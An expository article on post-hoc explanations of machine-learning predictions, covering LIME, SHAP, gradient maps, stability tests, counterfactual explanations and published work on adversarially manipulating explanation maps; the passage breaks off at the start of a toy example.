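# Stability tests and counterfactual explanations of machine-learning predictions

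## Explanations made after training and how they are tested

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule learned from past examples. A bank might train one on old credit applications and then use it on new ones. The model receives each application as a list of features, such as income, existing debts, years in the present job and missed payments, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". Every possible application can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into a region where applications are approved and a region where they are refused. The decision boundary is the set of points where the output changes. It is a straight line for a very simple rule, but for a large neural network, or for hundreds of decision trees voting together, it is usually too complicated for anyone to describe.

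Suppose the model refuses an application and the applicant asks why. Nobody at the bank can read the reason off the model's internal numbers, so the bank may turn to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training by a separate procedure called the explainer. The bank could instead use a model simple enough to read directly, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, the weights by which many language models combine the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that use.

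### Scoring the features

Many explainers return a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction. The definition of "contribution" varies by explainer, and three explainers are relevant below.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the model as a black box: the explainer can submit inputs and read the answers, nothing more. The idea of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is that a contorted boundary may look nearly straight from close up. LIME generates many altered versions of the input, asks the model for its answer on each, and fits a small linear model to those answers, with the nearest versions counting most. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the linear stand-in and $\pi(z)$ the weight that an altered version $z$ receives for its closeness to the original, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

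$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

subject to a cap on how many features $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For a text, the altered versions leave out words; for an image, they grey out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The list exposed the problem only because a reader could see that the words were irrelevant. A list of plausible words would not have raised suspicion, even if the model did not rely on them. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a linear approximation may not fit if the model is highly non-linear even close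 to the input. LIME draws its altered versions of the input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation.

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect from the model if one knows only the features in the set $S$. With no features known, this is the base value. Now reveal the features one at a time and note how much each one moves the expected output. The size of the move depends on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $F$ the set of all features, the score of feature $i$ is

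$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For example, suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each feature is "yes" half the time, independently of the other, so the base value is 1/4. For an input where both are "yes", revealing one feature raises the expected output to 1/2, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 1/4 when revealed first and 1/2 when revealed second, and its Shapley value is the average, 3/8. The two Shapley values and the base value add up to 1, the model's output.

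Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that simply add up feature scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The result does not specify how to compute $v(S)$ in practice. Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing, so the explainer has to average over plausible values for the missing ones. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, although features such as income and debts are almost certainly related. The exact sum also requires $v$ for every subset of features, more than a million for twenty features, so practical versions approximate it, often by sampling.

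For images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) describe a method that needs less computation in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They take the network's score for a class, such as "dog", and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel, which requires only one backward pass through the network. The resulting map shows the size of each derivative (for colour images, the largest across the colour channels), so it is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most. Raw maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Simonyan and colleagues nonetheless used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without any object positions. The error rate measures how well the bright pixels help to find the object, but not whether they show everything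 the network used, which could include the lawn around a dog.

These explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. In a model that is a weighted sum of its features, the gradient for income is the weight on income, which shows how much the prediction would change if income changed a little. If the features are independent, the SHAP score for income is that weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average income, which shows how far this applicant's income moved the prediction away from the average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a SHAP score of zero for income, however large the weight on income is.

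### Stability and faithfulness

A prediction can in principle be checked against what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid, but an explanation seldom can. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) therefore propose the more modest check of stability, which is whether findings stay consistent under small random changes to the data or the algorithm. They reason that an explanation that shifts dramatically under such changes is unlikely to be reliable. A claim of stability means little unless it specifies what was changed.

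| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws | Model, input, settings | Noise in the explainer |
| The input, slightly | Model, explainer | An over-sensitive explainer, or a model that really does treat the two inputs differently |
| The training data, or the seed that fixes the random choices in training | Training procedure, input | A new model that works differently, or noise in the explainer |
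| The explainer's settings, such as the number of samples | Model, input | A result that depends on the analyst's choices |
| The model, for another of similar accuracy | Task, input | More than one workable way to make the predictions |

The clearest test of an explainer is to rerun it with different random draws. For a given model, input and definition of $v$, the exact Shapley value is a single number, so if two runs return different numbers, at least one is inaccurate. Other tests depend on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the ones behind existing tests. One is that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reached them in similar ways, so an explainer that gives different explanations for them is wrong. This is plausible for many models, but a decision tree can reject two nearly identical applicants through different branches. Another assumption is that two models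 with the same predictions must reach them in the same way. This seems even less plausible, because if two features always rise and fall together in the data, one model can use the first and another the second and still make the same predictions on such data.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. It is the property we really want to measure, but stability does not guarantee it. Suppose an explainer returns the same list, "debts, income, missed payments, years in job, age", for every applicant and every model. It makes no random draws, and its list stays the same when the input, training data, settings or model changes. It would get a perfect score on every test in the table, but it would tell us nothing about the model because it never uses the model.

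The constant explainer also shows why an explainer with a high stability score needs a second test, in which the explanation ought to change. If one replaces the model with another that demonstrably uses different features, a faithful explainer must return a different list.

People can find an explanation convincing even if it does not accurately reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects that reasoning. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical explainer that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who trusts the nicer-looking explanations will make better decisions with this system than without it, although the highlighted words played no part in the model's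 decision. To work as described, the explainer would have to know which answers are right. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake it for the model's actual reasoning in predicting whether someone will reoffend.

Researchers can treat an explanation as a claim and test it on the model. In an erasure test, they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, or delete the lowest-ranked features and see whether it stays the same. But features interact, so the measured importance of one depends on which others the tester has already removed. In the toy model above, withholding one feature lowers the expected output from 1 to 1/2, while withholding the other afterwards lowers it only from 1/2 to 1/4. Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that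 a determined critic will always find some input on which an explainer fails. They argue for grading faithfulness by model, task and kind of input instead of demanding a yes or a no. That seems right, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave something out.

### Measuring how far two explanations agree

An explanation often ends in a short list, such as the five highest-scoring features. To compare two lists $A$ and $B$, one can use the Jaccard index, the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

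$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Lists that partly overlap score lower than one might guess. Two top-five lists that share four features contain six distinct features in total, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share three, the index is 3/7, or 0.43.

Whether 0.43 is good depends on how many features there were to choose from. Two lists of five drawn at random from ten features will share three or more half the time, but two drawn from a thousand will almost never share any. The index also ignores order within the lists, so it stays the same when a feature drops from first place to fifth but falls considerably when one slips from fifth to sixth. Rank correlation takes order into account. Kendall's version is the share of feature pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite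 orders, which gives 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The ideal way to see how an explanation depends on the training data would be to collect fresh data many times. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* for statistical estimates in general, resamples the existing data instead. An analyst draws one of the $n$ records at random, notes it, puts it back, and repeats this until the new dataset also has $n$ entries. Some records appear several times and others not at all. A particular record gets into the sample with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which is about $1-1/e$, or 0.632, for large $n$ (*Machine Learning Assessment*, 2019), so a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct original records. The analyst can then retrain the model on each of, say, a hundred such samples, explain each new model, and compare the explanations.

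Two bootstrap samples differ more than it may seem. The probability that a given record is in both samples is only about 0.40, and the probability that it is in at least one is about 0.86. The two training sets, taken as sets of distinct records, therefore have a Jaccard index of roughly 0.46, so some change in the resulting explanations is to be expected.

### "Why this rather than that?"

The refused applicant may have little use for a list of scores. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another specified output: "had your debts been lower by this much, the model would have approved the application". Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the usual formal version. For an input $x$ and a measure of distance $d$, the counterfactual is the input $x'$ that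 makes

$$d(x,x') \quad\text{as small as possible, subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

Geometrically, it is the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary, which a search procedure has to find.

The philosophical precursor is David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements from the 1970s. On that account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible worlds most like the actual one among those where A happens. The distance $d$ corresponds to Lewis's resemblance between worlds, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding what counts as close. The data do not determine whether an applicant with slightly lower debts is closer to the real applicant than one with one more year in the job, so whoever chooses $d$ must decide. The formula also specifies much less than a possible world. It changes entries in a row of data, and does not require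 a higher income to come with the longer hours or new job that would produce it.

The case for counterfactual explanations comes largely from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that explanations are contrastive. People ask "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unspoken. P is what happened, called the fact, and Q is an alternative that did not happen, called the foil. For example, saying that Elizabeth was hot explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice equally well.

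A contrast also makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods from their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs and a spider would have eight. A full explanation of why it is a beetle would also have to cover the eyes and wings. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) connects this to machine learning by arguing that a counterfactual explanation is contrastive in Miller's sense, since it identifies the changes in the input that would have led to the alternative outcome. In the credit case, the refusal is the fact, approval is the foil, and the altered application shows the difference between them.

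Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the view that every "why" question is about why one thing happened rather than another. They hold that some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, require the whole causal story and have no foil, meaning no alternative outcome to compare against. A refused loan applicant probably has a foil in mind, because she expected or at least hoped for approval. A bank's auditor might not. If high debts and missed payments are each enough for a refusal, a counterfactual has to change both to reverse the decision, but it would not show the auditor that each was sufficient by itself.

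Counterfactuals have one advantage over feature scores in testing, which is that anyone with access to the model can enter the altered application and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the counterfactual is valid. Stability is harder to interpret. For the same applicant, one run may produce a counterfactual with lower debts and another may produce one with an extra year in her job. Both can be true of the model, because several points on its decision boundary may be about equally close to her application.

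## Running the same explanation method twice on one prediction

Suppose the bank runs an explainer on the refused application and gets a list of five features, then runs it again and gets a different list. The model and the application are the same both times, and only the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, has changed. The difference between the lists must therefore come from the explainer.

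### Where the randomness enters

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIME works on tables of data such as loan applications. LIME creates its altered inputs by drawing artificial applicants at random, treating each feature as normally distributed and independent of the others, with an average and spread estimated from the real data. A setting called the kernel width determines how fast an artificial applicant's weight shrinks with distance from the applicant being explained. Before fitting its linear model, LIME selects a few features, usually with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

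Only the drawing of applicants is random, but feature selection can magnify its effect. A common way to compute the lasso adds features one at a time. It starts with the feature most correlated with the model's output, then adds the one most correlated with what the first leaves unexplained. If two features are nearly tied, a slightly different sample can change which one is chosen first, and this can change the later choices too. For images, the random step is choosing which patches to mask.

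Explainers estimate Shapley values from random draws because averaging over every order of the features would take too long. Shapley sampling draws an order at random, records how much the expected output changes when the feature being scored is revealed, and averages over many draws. The explainer usually fills in unrevealed features with random draws from the data, which adds a second source of randomness. KernelSHAP, a faster version by Lundberg and Lee, draws random subsets of features and estimates all the scores at once by linear regression.

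### How many draws a ranking needs

Suppose the exact Shapley values are 0.12 for debts and 0.10 for income, and single draws for each feature vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the draws are independent, the average of $n$ draws has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2/n}$. After 100 draws per feature this is 0.042, about twice the gap that the explainer is trying to detect. The probability that income comes out ahead of debts is therefore

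$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.3\sqrt{2/100}}\right)=\Phi(-0.47)\approx 0.32,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two separate runs will disagree about the order whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens about 43% of the time.

For the probability of a wrong order to fall to 5%, the gap must be 1.645 standard deviations wide, which requires about 1,220 draws for each feature. The required number of draws is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 requires almost 4,900. If the two features are exactly tied, no number of draws will settle the order, and the explainer should report a tie.

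### Agreement on text and images

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how often this happens. They used a version of the language model BERT trained to tell good reviews from bad ones, and explained its prediction for each of 500 restaurant reviews five times, with a different seed each time. The rank correlation below is Spearman's, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

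| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Top-five words shared | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

Researchers commonly use 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200, two runs share on average only about one of their top five words. The last row has only 25 draws, but it is the slowest of the five because the model must run again for every word revealed in each order.

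Yang and colleagues found that runs agreed less on longer texts, and that agreement had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They suggest that a short phrase can decide the label by itself, and that random masking seldom leaves a given phrase intact when there are many others. They also found that the average squared difference between two runs' scores is a poor guide to stability. With 25 samples, this difference was 0.00 to two decimal places, although the rankings were almost unrelated.

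Their own remedy is to train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly. This network is about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, and it gives the same answer every time because it makes no random draws when it explains a review. But its errors also repeat, so rerunning it can't expose them.

Explanations of images can look much more stable. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the division into patches fixed, and compared the rankings of the ten patches with the largest average weights. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.889. For ten complete rankings without ties, that corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88. Comparing this with the 0.16 for text exaggerates the difference in stability,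 because Lindl and colleagues ranked only the most influential patches, while Yang and colleagues ranked every word, including the many that hardly matter.

### Early diagnosis and remedies

Visani and colleagues worried that analysts would run LIME only once and accept the result if it looked reasonable. They proposed running it several times and computing two indices. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. Two lists of five features that share three score 0.6, whereas their Jaccard index would be 0.43. For the Coefficients Stability Index, they put a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and count how often the intervals for the same feature overlap in different runs.

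One test of the indices used 56,311 loan records pooled from Italian financial institutions, about 3% of them from bad payers. The model was a large set of decision trees using 20 features, of which LIME reported seven. With one choice of kernel width and regression penalty, ten LIME runs for a correctly classified good payer gave consistent explanations. The main reasons were a good credit-bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments. With a bad choice, the runs disagreed, and the indices detected the disagreement. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

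The second index is rather lenient because its intervals widen when there are fewer draws, so they can overlap even when the coefficients differ a lot. Two independent, correctly computed 95% intervals for the same value overlap about 99% of the time if they are equally wide, whatever that width is. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a precise coefficient.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) instead attached an uncertainty to the explanation. Its two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, replace the ordinary linear regression with a Bayesian one, which gives each feature a range of plausible scores, called a credible interval, as well as a single score. If the interval for debts runs from 0.05 to 0.19 and the one for income from 0.03 to 0.17, they overlap so much that the bank should not put much weight on which feature ranks higher. The analyst can also specify how narrow the intervals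 should be and get an estimate of how many perturbed inputs that requires. The paper's focused sampling technique directs queries to inputs where the linear model's prediction is least certain.

These intervals measure how well the explainer has estimated the coefficients of its linear model. They shrink as the explainer takes more draws, even if a linear model describes the classifier poorly near the applicant.

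In *S-LIME* (2021), Zhou, Hooker and Wang showed that LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction when it is run repeatedly. They trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on breast-cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run used 1,000 perturbed inputs and reported five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

Their remedy, S-LIME, adds a test each time the lasso is about to choose a feature. It takes the two leading candidates, with estimated correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and asks whether a fresh sample would probably put them in the same order. The choice stands if

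$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}},$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of the difference for a single draw and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The 2 is there because the repeat run would be as noisy as the first. If the test fails with a p-value $p$, S-LIME increases the sample to $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ and starts again. With 1,000 perturbed inputs and a p-value of 0.2, for example, the next attempt would use about 3,800. Zhou and colleagues recommend an upper limit on the sample size, because two equally important features could otherwise keep the procedure running indefinitely.

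### A guarantee for the ranking

S-LIME tests whether a choice of feature would recur on another run. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024; revised July 2025) gives a guarantee about the ranking that unlimited sampling would produce. Its method applies to any scores that are unbiased and approximately normal, such as averages of many independent draws.

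The first step is to sort the estimated scores and ask whether the top feature really belongs at the top. An ordinary test would be too generous, because the analyst chose which feature to test after seeing that it had won. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore compute the probability of so large a lead *given that this feature came first*. When only the runner-up is close, the p-value is

$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)\right],$$

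where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two estimates and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. This is twice the ordinary one-sided p-value. In the example above, estimates of 0.12 and 0.10 after 100 draws would give $p=0.64$, so the bank could not claim that debts matter more.

If the first feature passes against all the others, the procedure tests the second against everything below it, then the third, and stops at the first failure. If two features have passed, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ they are in the right order and above all the rest. A variant checks whether the right features are in, say, the top five, but not their order. Neither procedure needs the usual correction for making many comparisons, which would make it harder to verify anything.

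This works for scores that somebody has already computed. If the ranking fails, the natural response is to draw more samples and test again until it passes, but repeated testing makes a false success more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid however often one looks at the data, but it demands stronger evidence. StableSHAP discards the draws for the two features it could not separate and replaces them with a larger sample. The size required for each feature is

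$$n'=\left(\frac{Z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2),$$

with $s_i$ and $s_j$ the standard deviations of single draws. For the running example at $\alpha=0.05$ this comes to about 1,730. If the true gap is 0.02, a new sample of that size would pass only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest a margin such as 10%, which improves the odds only slightly.

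The experiments covered 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with 50 explanations per input. In checks of finished rankings, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 combinations of dataset, explainer, procedure and limit. StableSHAP's error rate also stayed within its limits but sometimes reached them exactly, at 10% and 20%. This may be because every retest is another chance to make a mistake, even with fresh data.

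The guarantee often covers little of the list. On a German credit dataset with 20 features and an error limit of 5%, the method could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. At a limit of 20%, the median applicant had two verified ranks. Across ten combinations of dataset and error limit, SPRT-SHAP verified the full order of the top five features within its sampling budget in only one. A bank that lists five ranked reasons on a refusal letter may therefore be unable to support the order of three or four of them.

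### Choosing which perturbed inputs to try

Drawing more samples is expensive when each query to the model is slow. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, try to learn more from each query instead. Their method, EAGLE, begins with ten random perturbed inputs and fits the same kind of Bayesian linear model as BayesLIME. It then generates 1,000 candidates and scores each candidate $z$ by

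$$\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz,$$

where $\pi(z)$ is the weight for closeness and the matrix $V$ records the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The second part is large when $z$ involves features whose scores are still poorly known. EAGLE sends the ten best candidates to the model, updates $V$ and repeats until it has used 500 queries. BayesLIME's focused sampling also favours uncertain directions, but it ignores how close a candidate is to the original input.

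Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features across repeated runs on 50 inputs per dataset. The table shows the average Jaccard index for EAGLE and four competing methods. *GLIME* (2023) introduced a version of LIME that samples perturbed inputs close to the original from the start, and Tilia replaces LIME's linear model with a small decision tree.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | GLIME | Tilia | EAGLE |
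|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.834 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.546 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Adult (income) | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.559 | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.624 | 0.647 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.519 | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.734 | 0.825 |

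Two lists of five features that share four have an index of 0.67, so LIME typically changes about one feature in five between runs on the tabular data. EAGLE is more stable than LIME on all six datasets, but less stable than Tilia on COMPAS and GLIME on ImageNet. BayesLIME is hardly more stable than LIME on the tabular data, despite its more careful sampling.

The comparison gives every method the same number of queries, which favours EAGLE when queries are fast. On COMPAS, 500 queries took EAGLE 8.16 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds. If LIME's running time keeps growing at the rate Chugh and colleagues measured, LIME could make roughly 40,000 queries in the time EAGLE needs for 500, and with that many it might well be more stable than EAGLE. EAGLE makes more sense for a model that is slow or costly to run.

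DLIME uses clusters in the data to avoid random perturbations, so it should return nearly the same list every time. Yet in the comparison it scored only between 0.12 and 0.41 on the four tables, which is hard to explain. Something else may have varied between its runs.

### What more draws cannot settle

With enough draws LIME's coefficients do settle down. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, prove this for a version of LIME without a regression penalty. For an image with $d$ patches and a kernel width $\nu$, the number of draws that their proof requires for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to

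$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the kernel width from 1 to 1/2 multiplies this by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. The formula gives a number that is certainly sufficient, and the number needed in practice may be far smaller. *GLIME* derives a bound with the same dependence on width. The reason is that a narrow kernel gives almost no weight to most of the altered images, so LIME bases its answer on very few of them.

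But the value on which the coefficients settle also depends on the kernel width. Let $x$ be the difference between some applicant's income and the applicant's actual income, in convenient units, and suppose the model's score changes by $f(x)=x^3-x$. A small rise in income lowers the score and a large one raises it. If LIME's draws, after weighting, follow a normal distribution around the applicant with standard deviation $s$, the slope it finds with unlimited draws is

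$$\frac{E[x\,f(x)]}{E[x^2]}=3s^2-1.$$

At $s=0.3$ the slope is −0.73, and LIME reports that income counts against the applicant. At $s=1$ the slope is +2, and income counts in her favour. Both results would be reproducible. The first describes the effect of small changes in income and the second the effect of large ones, so the bank has to decide which it wants before it runs the explainer. In practice it may accept the default. Chugh and colleagues used what they describe as LIME's standard width, $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, a rule of thumb that does not depend on the shape of the model.

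Choosing the kernel width by stability alone would be a mistake, because a wider kernel reduces the noise by letting more of the draws count but also makes the explanation less local. With an extremely wide kernel, every applicant would get nearly the same coefficients, much like with the constant explainer that ignores the model. Visani and two of his co-authors proposed a compromise in *OptiLIME* (2020), which looks for the most stable width that still gives a good linear fit near the applicant. This makes the trade-off explicit, though someone still has to decide how good the fit must be.

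Image explanations depend in the same way on what replaces a masked patch. LIME normally fills it with the patch's average colour. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of them led LIME to rank the plaster first. When they used a generative model to paint in a plausible background, the plaster came first. Across their 100 photographs, the generative method was slightly less stable than LIME, with a concordance of 0.852 against 0.889, but it did slightly better on a test that crops the photograph to the highlighted region and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object.

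Shapley values avoid the kernel-width problem, but computing them requires an assumption about the hidden features. Suppose a model uses only income, and debts rise and fall exactly with income in the data. If the explainer fills in hidden features independently, income gets all the credit and debts get none. If it fills them in with values that are likely given the revealed features, each gets half, because debts reveal as much as income does. The two calculations define $v(S)$ differently, so they converge to different exact answers. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure could verify the first ranking with high confidence, but under the second definition it would correctly leave the two features unranked.

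## Changing an image slightly and explaining it again

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues involves no randomness, so running it twice on the same photograph gives an identical map. Testing the stability of such an explainer requires changing something, such as the photograph.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, final version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to an image that people would not notice and that would change the explanation as much as possible without changing the network's label. They had in mind cases such as a doctor who uses an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and the network labels both malignant, it would be alarming for their explanations to highlight different places.

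### The attack on the maps

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three kinds of feature attribution, the simplest of which was the gradient map. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the image being explained, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes the network's score back layer by layer, in proportion to how far each unit's activation differs from its value on a reference image.

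For an image $x$ with explanation $I(x)$, they looked for the change $\delta$ that makes

$$D\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{as large as possible, subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i,$$

with the label unchanged. $D$ measures how different two explanations are. Their algorithm calculates which direction to move each colour value in order to increase $D$, moves it by 0.5, and repeats this 300 times without ever exceeding the limit $\epsilon$. It then returns the altered image with the largest $D$ among those that kept their label. One version of $D$ rewards lower scores for the pixels that were originally most important, and another rewards moving the map's centre of mass. A third rewards higher scores in a region that the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attackers used this last version to move the highlighted area from the truck to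 a cloud above it.

The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. After this change alone, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 for each of the three explainers. The deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further. Integrated gradients was the hardest explainer to attack, possibly because it averages many gradients.

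The 30% figure is easy to over-interpret. A typical photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about 2% of their pixels. The measure also counts a pixel as lost even if the brightness has only shifted to the pixel next to it. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The attacks on the centre of mass are stronger evidence because they produced changes that people could see.

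They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. They trained a network on 1,000 pictures to distinguish roses from sunflowers. When they changed each colour value in the test images by at most 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

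Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. If $h$ is the explanation, $g$ the network's output and $h^t$ the map they wanted, they searched for an altered image $x'$ with a small value of

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much weight to put on keeping the output the same. They could give a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat, and in one case the map consisted of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tried this on 100 images for each of six explainers. Every label stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

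### Change in explanation per unit of change in input

An attack shows that a bad case exists, but comparing explainers requires a number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed one based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. For an explainer that returns a list of scores $e(x)$, their measure is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

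the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The measure is local because nobody expects two very different applicants to have similar explanations. No value of $L$ counts as good in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods.

Nobody can try every neighbouring input, so they searched for the maximum using at most 200 explanations per point, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The result is a lower bound, because a longer search might find a larger value. For categorical data, where a tiny change has no meaning, they took the maximum over neighbouring points in the test set instead.

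On handwritten digits, all seven explainers that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested changed considerably, and LIME changed the most. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the gradient map changed beyond recognition. They attribute LIME's result to its use of a few large patches, but its random draws could also contribute. If an explainer gives different answers even for identical inputs, the difference between explanations does not shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$, so the ratio of that difference to the distance between the inputs can grow without limit. Comparing LIME with a gradient map on this measure is fair only if LIME uses the same random seed, or enough draws, for both inputs.

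### Two correct explanations

It is tempting to blame the explainer when $L$ is large. A very small model shows why this can be wrong. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2),$$

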